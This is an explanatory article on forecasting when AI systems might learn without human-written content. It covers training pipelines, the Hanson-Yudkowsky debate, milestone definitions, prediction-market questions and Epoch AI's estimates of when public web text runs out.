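# When AI systems could learn without human-made content: how to estimate the date

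## How AI systems depend on material made by people

Most of today's AI systems learn from material that people made. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its command of language and most of its factual knowledge from text that people wrote. Developers then shape its behaviour with sample replies, ratings, exercises and ways of marking them, which also depend on human input. People produce text and expert judgement at a limited rate, so how fast AI can progress depends partly on whether and when AI systems could do without them. Few forecasters have tried to predict directly when that might happen, so an estimate has to draw on evidence about each kind of human input.

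### How developers train a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model takes as input and produces as output. Tokens are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, so "lighthouses" might become "light" and "houses". The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "water boils at 100 degrees", it should assign a high probability to "Celsius". The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the human writer used. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for nine tenths. The training software adjusts the parameters to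 lower the penalty, and repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

When a model learns to predict the next word of a text, the right answer is the word the writer used, so nobody has to mark its predictions. People supply the text (web pages, books, scientific papers, program code) and decide how much of each kind to include.

Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. By this rule, a developer with more compute can enlarge the model, the training text or both. Enlarging the model alone soon yields little improvement, so faster chips raise the demand for text.

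Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may add a second request, because on cooking forums one request often follows another. Developers correct this by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies. They pay people to write both, then train the model to predict the replies, using the same penalty as in pretraining. The demonstrations contain far less text than the pretraining data, but each one takes somebody's working time, and a request about tax law or organic chemistry needs a specialist.

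The next stage uses people's ratings, because picking the better of two replies is often easier than writing a good one. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give replies scores that predict the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so if A scores one point higher than B, there is a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which replies that the reward model scores higher become more likely. The reward model can score far more replies than the raters saw, but only as accurately as it has learned their judgement.

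Reinforcement learning can also work with a checker, which is anything that determines whether an answer is right without human review. Suppose a developer gives the model a programming task and a set of tests. The model writes sixteen programs, and four pass. Training then makes the steps that led to those four more likely. Nobody showed the model a solution, so it can find methods that no human demonstrator would have written. However, if all sixteen fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers start with a pretrained model partly because training on human text has already made it capable enough for some attempts to succeed.

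People contribute at this stage too, by writing the tasks, the tests or reference answers, and often a simulator, such as a mock online shop in which a model practises placing orders. The setting, tasks and scoring method together are called the environment. People also devised the learning method that every stage relies on, which consists of the network design, the training objective and the code that runs them.

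| Stage | What people supply | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, and decisions about what to include | Text from models or programs |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Requests with worked replies | Replies from an earlier model |
| Training on human ratings | Comparisons of replies, and guidelines for raters | Comparisons by another model that follows written principles |
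| Reinforcement learning with checkers | Tasks, tests, reference answers, simulators | Tasks and checks that AI systems produce |
| All stages | The code of the learning method | AI systems that do the research |

Many of these substitutes are synthetic data, which is training data that a model or a program produced. Synthetic data varies in how much it depends on human writing. A short program can print a million multiplication exercises with their answers, such as 37 × 48 = 1,776, without using any human text. A model can also produce synthetic data by rewriting an encyclopaedia article as a list of questions and answers, but every fact in that list came from people's writing. If a company reports only that it trained a model largely on synthetic data, readers can't tell how much the model depended on human content.

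In self-play, a system produces its own opponents or tasks and learns from the results. A program for noughts and crosses can begin with random moves, play thousands of games against a copy of itself, and make the winner's moves more likely after each game. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games stay at the right difficulty. The program uses the rules of the game, which people wrote, to check who won. No one has a set of rules that can judge results in medicine or law as easily.

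### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

People were debating whether machines need accumulated human knowledge before large language models existed. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the future of AI on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. They debated "foom", the idea that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world within weeks. Human content was relevant because a small, isolated project could hardly overtake everyone else if its AI first had to acquire most of what humanity knows.

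Hanson separated a mind's architecture, the general structure that lets it learn, from its content, the many facts, routines and strategies it holds. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from its content. He compared this to New York, which is powerful because so many people there do so many specific things. A better-planned city in the desert, he argued, would attract few of them. A machine left to rediscover the world alone would stay far behind people unless it had an almost inconceivable advantage at learning, so he thought it would have to inherit what people have already learned. Likewise, he expected that a group of humans with improved brains, isolated in a forest, would still lose to ordinary people who had their culture to draw on.

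Hanson's evidence came partly from economics. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he pointed out that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that large, widely useful insights are rare. He also relied on the experience of AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand.

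Yudkowsky argued from a comparison of humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have nearly the same parts, and the two lines separated only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Yet humans do science and chimpanzees do not, and chimpanzees don't outperform humans in any branch of science by knowing more of the relevant facts. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in architecture had let humans produce in hours the kind of content that evolution had needed millions of years to produce. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights of some depth to build a working AI. Hanson attributed the difference between humans and chimpanzees to language, which had allowed humans to pass on and accumulate culture. He considered this a threshold that a species crosses once, and saw no reason to expect a series of further architectural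 jumps of that size.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted a machine that would reach broad competence without any human material. Yudkowsky's claim was about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a given skill. Hanson overstated it in one post, describing the AI Yudkowsky expected as a machine that reinvents everything from its architecture and raw data, with little need for human culture. Yudkowsky objected that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later he wrote that a well-designed mind would need much less data than a human but "does not use zero data". He thought a small group of programmers acting as teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, would be enough. In the live debate he described an AI that absorbs information from the internet at great speed.

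There was still disagreement about how fast a machine could produce its own knowledge. Yudkowsky observed that if a computer did what a brain does, but a million times faster, it would complete a year of thought in about 31 seconds. An audience member replied that, however fast it could think, a machine would still have to wait for mines and factories to build things. Yudkowsky answered that it might build faster infrastructure for itself, as humans once did. The objection also applies to learning, because faster computation doesn't shorten a physical experiment, whereas a computer can play Go as fast as its chips allow.

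### How the dispute looks after language models

In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that became superhuman without studying any human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because centuries of accumulated human skill seemed to him to have mattered little. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He also said that Hanson's view could still hold if the real world is full of facts that even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly.

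*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, checked whose predictions in the debate had held up. The reviewer judged Yudkowsky right about Cyc, which later systems never needed, and Hanson right about computing power, which mattered far more than Yudkowsky had expected. The reviewer found it harder to decide who was right about human content. AlphaGo Zero was some evidence for Yudkowsky, although Hanson had replied that his view always allowed narrow tools to advance quickly without much content. Language models were evidence for Hanson. GPT-4, then the most general system available, had learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model listed 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section. The reviewer concluded that Hanson comes out slightly ahead if language models matter more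 than AlphaGo Zero for the future of general AI, and that perhaps Yudkowsky does if they matter less.

As evidence, the reviewer says that neither DeepMind's agents for the video game StarCraft II nor OpenAI's agents for Dota 2 could train without starting from human data. This is right for StarCraft II but doubtful for Dota 2, because OpenAI reported that its agents learned by self-play, without recorded human games.

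Readers who commented on the review were also divided. One would have given Hanson the point outright, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating human experts and game-playing programs have been the exception. Another recalled that Hanson admired Cyc because he expected people to enter knowledge by hand, skill by skill, which is very different from feeding raw text to one large network. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay that much of its discussion of AlphaGo Zero also applies to GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple architecture with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs.

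Language models seem to have borne out half of each man's view. One fairly simple design worked across a huge range of subjects, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but only after training on more human content than any person could read in a lifetime. The review predates the spread of large-scale reinforcement learning with checkers from late 2024 onwards. That method somewhat favours Yudkowsky's view, since models now gain part of their skill from their own attempts. But the network making those attempts has already learned from human text, so the result does not show what the same method would achieve without it.

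### Why the answer affects forecasts

If models need human content, its supply can limit their progress. A developer that triples its training text every year needs nine times as much after two years, but the amount people write does not grow that fast. Ratings, tasks and tests are also hard to scale, because they take hours of work from people with scarce skills. A forecaster who expects these inputs to remain necessary should expect progress to slow as they run short or become expensive. One who thinks models can generate adequate replacements will look instead at the supply of chips, electricity and research ideas.

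The date depends on cost as well as need. *GPT-Zero*, a question on the prediction site Manifold that grew out of the LessWrong review, asks whether anyone will by 2030 develop an AI that acquires knowledge on the scale of GPT-4 through its own experiments and deductions rather than by mimicking people. The question's author expects developers to build such systems once they have exhausted human content, but concedes that reusing existing human writing may always be cheaper. In that case, a method for learning without human content could exist for years before any company had a reason to train a large system with it.

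## Deciding what would count as learning without human content

Suppose a company stops adding human text to its training data this year but keeps improving its models by paying doctors and programmers to write exercises for them. It no longer needs more text, but it needs more of its experts' time. One forecaster might conclude that the models have stopped depending on human content, and another that they depend on it as much as ever. Before estimating a date, a forecaster has to decide which change the date refers to.

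### Three milestones and how to test for them

The least demanding milestone is growth without new human text, which developers reach when their models keep improving although the human text they train on no longer grows. An outsider can check this by comparing a developer's successive models. The amount of distinct human text, counting each document once however often the model reads it, should stay level over at least two new generations, while scores rise on exams written after training ended. One generation is weak evidence, because a developer can get a single gain by filtering its old text better. Licensed archives, transcribed videos and users' conversations count as new human text. A small update on recent events is acceptable, because no method could work out last month's election result from older documents. Most companies keep their training data secret, so the test needs an auditor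 or an open project such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, which publishes the text it trains on.

Training without human tasks or answers means that a base model trained on human text improves across many fields using only tasks and checks that AI systems produce. To test this, examiners choose exams in, say, law, medicine, history and programming, and keep them from the developer. The developer then trains a base model further, using general tools such as a Python interpreter but no exercises, reference answers, demonstrations or ratings from people. The model passes if its scores rise in most fields, including some in which no program can mark the answers. Training a second copy of the base model on human-written tasks with the same computing power would show how much of the usual gain the AI-made tasks deliver. Examiners should also ask what went into pretraining, because some developers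 include worked exercises in its last part.

Learning from scratch is far more demanding, because a system must reach broad competence with no human text, demonstrations or ratings at any stage. It must start with random parameters, and an auditor must be able to trace all its later inputs. Written exams are hard to use because a system trained without human text can't read the questions. Examiners could instead set practical problems, such as designing a bridge in a simulator or predicting how a chemical mixture will behave, in enough fields to rule out specialized systems.

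| Human input | Growth without new human text | Training without human tasks or answers | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human text | Allowed | Allowed in pretraining | Excluded |
| Additional human text | Excluded | Allowed in pretraining | Excluded |
| Demonstrations and ratings | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tasks and ways of marking them | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed as goals built into an environment |
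| General tools and instrument readings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The code of the learning method | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Systems could reach the milestones in a different order. A system might learn from scratch in a world where people had set the goals, but it would still rely on human-made tasks, which the middle milestone rules out.

### Hard cases

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no records of human games. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, while records of masters' games show which moves are good. Learning from scratch allows the rules and excludes the records, so AlphaGo Zero falls short only because it can do nothing but play Go. Breadth is hard to achieve. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, list many games that reinforcement learning systems mastered,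 but add that these systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones.

Rules are harder to separate from knowledge in a richer environment. David Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns from its own experience. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes an agent with no pretraining and no imitation, learning "in a world built to teach it". That is close to learning from scratch, but somebody has to build the world. If its designers include simulated patients who respond to drugs as the textbooks predict, a system that experiments on them will rediscover what the textbook writers already knew. An outsider should therefore ask which human findings went into the simulator. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in the same company, describes the company's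 goal as learning "beyond the limits of human-generated data". That description would also fit a system that began with human text and later went beyond it.

In the next case, a model sets its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming puzzles and solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the results. They supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have managed without it. But they started with base models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had trained on human text, and they wrote the prompts that asked for puzzles. Their method is an attempt to train a model without human tasks or answers, and it doesn't show whether a model could learn from scratch. Because the interpreter is a general tool, it doesn't disqualify the method, but tests that people had written for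 particular puzzles would.

A model may also train only on text that an older model wrote. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, describes two methods, in which the older model either rephrases existing pages or writes from its own knowledge. In both cases the knowledge still comes indirectly from people, so the new model has not learned from scratch. To establish growth without new human text, the auditor also has to check what the older model was trained on. Otherwise a developer could train the older model on new human text, have it write the training data for the newer one, and truthfully report that the newer one was trained on nothing written by people.

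Measurements are easier to accept. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratory scientists had worked out. The scientists chose which proteins to study and spent years on the work, but how a protein folds doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A system that learns from scratch can use data of this kind, although AlphaFold itself is much too narrow to qualify. Recordings of people are harder to classify. A system can use footage from a car's camera as sensor readings, to learn how objects move, or as demonstrations, to learn to copy the driver.

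The last case is a system that learns a language by talking to people. Silver and Sutton define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, and they concede in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". Their example is a dog, which learns entirely from experience, some of it with humans. They would accept a person's report of whether a cake was tasty after eating it, because the report measures a result. They object to relying on an expert who judges the recipe before anyone bakes it, because the system then can't discover anything the expert fails to appreciate. The milestone can use the same distinction to separate measurements of results from ratings made beforehand.

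Conversation provides more human content than a report on a cake, because it supplies human sentences. Under the strict definition, a system that learns English by talking with people has not learned from scratch. Yet it could hardly learn English any other way, since a language is a set of conventions among its speakers. A reasonable compromise is to test the system before the lessons start and count the words it hears during them. If it could already design bridges, the lessons only taught it to explain them, but if it learned engineering from the engineers it talked to, it used the conversations as it would a textbook.

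### What the GPT-Zero question settles

The Manifold question *GPT-Zero*, which traders put at 33% in July 2025, sets a standard close to learning from scratch. Its full criteria require the AI to match GPT-4's scale, cover similar topics and be similarly useful. The AI may learn by observation, experiment and deduction, but not by mimicking humans. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the standard stays fixed while the leading models improve. The question counts only systems revealed before 2030, so it is a forecast of a public demonstration and excludes secret systems.

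In the comments, one trader asked about a system that collects text from the internet, generates synthetic data from it and trains on the result. The question's author answered that this is not very different from training on the internet directly. Another trader proposed a model that searches the web, runs experiments in code and stores what it finds. The author ruled out the web search because the AI has to derive its knowledge itself, not copy human culture. These answers rule out a model trained on another model's text and any agent that looks up facts people have published.

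The author was more permissive about knowledge of people. A trader objected that most of what GPT knows concerns humans, and could not see how an AI would learn it without studying them. The author replied that observing humans differs from studying what they say about themselves. By that rule, an AI could learn what people pay for bread by watching a market, but it would have to read something to find out who wrote a particular Victorian novel.

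*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) separates universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying and nesting that recur in many kinds of data, from contingent information, which is specific to one world. A computer can generate universal structure by itself, but facts about a particular world have to come from contact with that world. GPT-4 can answer questions about many contingent facts, including dates, laws and football results, that survive mainly in writing. If "similar topics" covers all of these, hardly any system could pass without reading. If it covers only what an AI could observe or deduce, a system strong in science might pass without any knowledge of history. The criteria don't specify how much history a system could lack and still pass.

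They also don't mention human-built simulators, goals that people set, or learning a language through conversation. They don't make clear whether a model pretrained on text could qualify by later discovering a comparable amount on its own. The author's remark about deriving knowledge from scratch suggests that it couldn't, and a trader who assumes it could is forecasting a much easier achievement.

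### Weaker questions about synthetic data

Other market questions sound similar but have much weaker requirements. One is Manifold's *Will any widely used LLM be pre-trained with abstract synthetic data before 2030?*, where LLM stands for large language model. It defines abstract synthetic data as the output of an algorithm that fits in 100 megabytes, such as one that writes random programs and runs them. That limit excludes most human knowledge, since 100 megabytes holds the plain text of only about 200 novels, while GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But the question sets no minimum share for the synthetic data and allows human text. A developer could satisfy it by taking 1% of its pretraining data from such an algorithm and the rest from the web, so traders' 72% estimate implies little about *GPT-Zero*. Even in the future the question's author imagines, models would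 train on abstract puzzles first and then learn about the real world from further training or examples.

Manifold's *By 2025 will there be a competitive large language model* asked whether over half of a model's training data could come from a language model. The model needed at least 20 billion parameters and results close to those of a model trained on human text alone. Output from ordinary programs, which is the data the 100-megabyte question is about, did not count. A training stage on purely human text was allowed and, according to a reply in the comments, so was training on text written by a stronger model.

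The percentage of training data that comes from people is a poor measure of how much a model depends on human data. A developer might train one model on 10 trillion tokens of human text, and the next on 15 trillion human tokens plus 20 trillion written by a model. The newer model's data would be 57% model-written, enough for the Manifold question, but the developer would have used 50% more human text and so would not have reached even growth without new human text. A small share of human data can also matter a good deal. Silver and Sutton report that DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. AlphaProof did not learn from scratch, even though human proofs made up only about 0.1% of the total.

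In a comment on Manifold's *By 2025 end, will it be generally agreed upon that LLM produced text/code > human text/code for training LLMs?*, one trader said they would bet no on one reading of the question, but probably yes if it meant that models clean, summarise or filter the data for later models.

### Common misreadings

A shortage of human text doesn't show that AI can learn without people. Silver and Sutton write that developers have used up most of the high-quality data that can improve a strong system, or soon will. They conclude that progress requires a new source of data, but this doesn't establish that a replacement works. When text runs short, models may stall, or developers may keep improving them with tasks and ratings from experts, as in the example of the company that hires doctors and programmers. A developer could also keep improving models without new human text while plenty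 of unused text remained, if it found something cheaper or better.

The other common mistake is to read "zero data" in a paper's title as learning from scratch. R-Zero, G-Zero and *J-Zero* (2026) all have the phrase in their titles. It usually means that the researchers supplied no further examples after pretraining. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle images as well as text, and copies of a single base model play all three roles in its training. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents "without training data", but it too starts from a base model, and the agents find their answers through a search engine. *GPT-Zero* would rule out both the base model and the search engine. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) has a more accurate title. It starts from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models and builds on R-Zero, in which a model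 writes both the questions and the answers, by adding a few human examples to guide the questions.

Cowsik and colleagues use "zero data" more literally. They start two networks with random parameters. One writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the other learns to predict the output. The first network earns a higher reward when its programs help the second build on its recent progress. Neither network trains on anything people wrote, but the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by how well the trained models predicted web pages. They call this limited leakage. It is a minor breach of the rule against human text at any stage, because a handful of settings can carry very little knowledge.

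The experiment's models lack broad competence. All have fewer than 25 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The researchers tested how well the models predict text, images and sound, and whether they can pick up simple rules from examples, such as reversing a string. They regard the method as a way to study universal structure and do not expect it to replace natural data.

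## Estimating when human-written text runs out

The first milestone, growth without new human text, depends partly on how long developers can keep finding more text. Researchers can estimate how much text the public web holds and look up how much of it recent models used, so they have better data for estimating when text will run out than for most other dates in this subject. Text "runs out" when a single training run would use all the public text worth training on. Developers could keep using that text, but they could add little to it beyond what people had newly written.

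The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the supply of human-written text with the amount developers use. A 2024 revision gave a median forecast of 2028 for when that text will run out.

### How much usable text there is

The revised calculation starts with the number of web pages in Google's index. The researchers took a large sample of web text, picked 100 words, and measured how common each one was. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand, and Google reports 250 million pages that contain it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so these central values give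 roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that drew each value from its range gave a median of 510 trillion.

As a check, they estimated how much people write, using user statistics from large platforms. They calculated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up all earlier years gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach. They treat this total as an upper limit on the indexed web.

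Much of this text is advertising, duplicates or gibberish. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. They based this range on experiments in which other researchers filtered web text and trained models on what was left. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treated as multiplying the supply by three to five. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and counting that three times gives about 300 trillion. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put this adjusted figure, the effective stock, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

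The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold. The finding that models can train on the same text more than once with little loss raised it by a further factor of two to five. Both changes concerned which text is usable and didn't depend on a new measurement of the web. Together they moved the estimate by a factor of 10 to 25 in two years, which is at least the full width of the current 90% interval, so a forecaster should treat that interval as too narrow.

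### How fast developers use it

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. They first fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, and found that training datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year. The largest dataset at the time held around 10 trillion tokens.

The other projection starts from computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs C = 6ND operations. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6). A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Epoch AI expected in 2028, would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens. This projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows, because chips, electricity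 and money limit how far compute can grow.

The researchers gave the two projections equal weight and compared the result with the effective stock, which they expected to grow by at most 10% a year. The combined projection reaches the effective stock in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

### Working out a date

A reader can reproduce the core of this calculation with one formula. If the largest dataset today has D tokens and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches the stock S when D × gᵗ = S, so

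t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

where t is the number of years from the date of D. For D, Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025. For g, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives 2.7. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, t = ln(300/36) / ln(2.7) = 2.12 / 0.99, or about 2.1 years, which leads to June 2027.

Epoch AI has published other growth rates, probably because the estimate depends on which models and years are included in the fit. The table also shows the rates of 2.4 from the 2024 revision and 3.7 from Epoch AI's page of dataset sizes.

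| Yearly growth | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | June 2026 | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 2.7 | May 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 3.7 | February 2026 | December 2026 | November 2027 |

A tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by less than three years, because demand grows exponentially. If demand grows 2.7-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the date by ln(2) / ln(2.7) = 0.7 years, or about eight months, and halving it brings the date forward by the same amount. The formula assumes a fixed stock, but letting the stock grow by 5% a year delays the middle date by only about six weeks.

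Epoch AI's list has one much larger value for D, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would put the middle date in the spring of 2026. That value was probably estimated from training compute. The list gives the model's training compute as 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so the six-operations rule implies 160 trillion tokens. Such an estimate would also include repeated text and the model's own output during reinforcement learning.

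Overtraining brings the date forward. Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than would make the best use of their training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about ten times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. At a fixed amount of compute, a ratio k times higher takes √k times as much text, so fivefold overtraining needs about 2.2 times the text and hundredfold overtraining ten times. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained fivefold and by 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold, which might be profitable if customers care enough about price. The formula gives nearly the same shifts. At 2.4-fold annual growth, they are ln(2.2) / ln(2.4) = 0.9 years and ln(10) / ln(2.4) = 2.6 years.

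The correction for overtraining applies only when D is projected from compute. Qwen3's largest version has 235 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 150 tokens per parameter, so its dataset size already reflects overtraining. Subtracting another year from an estimate that starts with this dataset would count overtraining twice.

### What could stretch the supply

The cheapest way to stretch the supply is to train on the same text more often. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models on repeated text and measured how much the repeats helped. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) sums up their findings, about four passes cost almost nothing in quality, worthwhile gains continue to about 16, and they end at around 40. Muennighoff and colleagues described this with the formula

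effective tokens = U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes then count as 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text and 16 passes as about 10.5, and no amount of repetition can count as more than 16.

In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that too many passes do harm, because the model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. This overfitting starts sooner when the model is large and the text is scarce. They therefore added a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes and with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. In one test with 500 million distinct tokens, the older formula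 gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models with the same amount of compute, and the larger one predicted new text better.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five passes in models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models trained on 300. At those points, the repeated text is worth 3 and 5.5 times as much as a single pass, respectively, close to the factor of three to five that Epoch AI assumed. However, these models had at most 361 million parameters, and nobody has published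 a comparable test at the size of a leading model.

With plenty of computing power, developers can get more out of a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. They raised weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited computing power, this would match the best result of ordinary training while using 5.17 times less text. Ordinary training in that comparison already repeats its text, so the gain should come on top of the gain from repetition. If it held for the largest models, it would delay exhaustion by about 1.7 years, assuming the amount of text used for training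 grows 2.7-fold a year.

The full gain is probably out of reach at that scale. The largest single model in these experiments had seven parameters for every token of text. A developer with 30 trillion tokens would need 210 trillion parameters to match that ratio, over a hundred times as many as DeepSeek's largest model has. Some of the benefit doesn't require such a large model, since Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the group's advantage. Lovelace and colleagues also found that weight decay at ten times the usual strength cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

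Developers could also enlarge their models without adding text. In the usual formula for a model's prediction error, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, but the third depends only on the amount of text D, so it limits how far the error can fall. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver the same gains as up to 100 times more compute with unlimited text, but this would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They think this could keep models improving for three to six years, at a falling rate.

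Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens of non-public text. Adding both would delay the date when text runs out by about a year and a half. They doubt developers will get much of this text, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and rival companies own it. Paying people to write more would cost too much. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

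Images and video are harder to count, since nobody knows how much text a picture can replace. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 30 tokens per image or second of video, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred per image. They got 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, too little to change their conclusions. *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might multiply the public stock by ten or more. A factor of ten would move the middle date in the table from June 2027 to autumn 2029, but only if a model learned as much from this material as from text. So far, models have done worse on questions about pictures than on harder questions in plain text.

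### What could shrink it

Many website owners have begun to block the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within about a year, owners had fully restricted about 5% of its tokens through robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may collect. The share was 28% among the most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

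These losses have a fairly small effect on the date. If developers lost 45% of the effective stock, they would run out about seven months earlier, and if they lost 5%, three weeks earlier. Many developers also keep copies from before the restrictions, and robots.txt stops only crawlers whose operators obey it. The restrictions may do more harm to the quality of the available text, because the owners of well-edited sites have more reason to restrict access than the owners of abandoned ones.

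Pages also disappear. According to studies that Villalobos and colleagues collected, between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, though some of the content reappears at another address. This may help explain why Google's index has shown no clear growth over a decade, even though people kept publishing. A stricter quality standard would have a larger effect. If developers could use only 10% of web text instead of 20%, the stock would halve and the date would come eight months sooner.

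### How the forecast compares with recent models

If datasets had grown 2.7-fold from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the largest would have reached about 97 trillion by April 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models that month (NVIDIA, 2026) and reports training them on more than 32 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a Korean-focused model, gives a training total of 12.5 trillion tokens, equivalent to more than 15 trillion for other models because Motif's software fits more text into each token. Such differences in counting shift the estimated date by only a couple of months.

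The largest disclosed dataset therefore hardly changed in a year, but individual developers kept adding data. DeepSeek's previous major model, from December 2024, used 15 trillion tokens, so its datasets grew about 1.8-fold a year. If the largest datasets grow at that rate from 36 trillion tokens in April 2026, they will reach 100 trillion in early 2028, 300 trillion in late 2029 and 1,000 trillion at the end of 2031.

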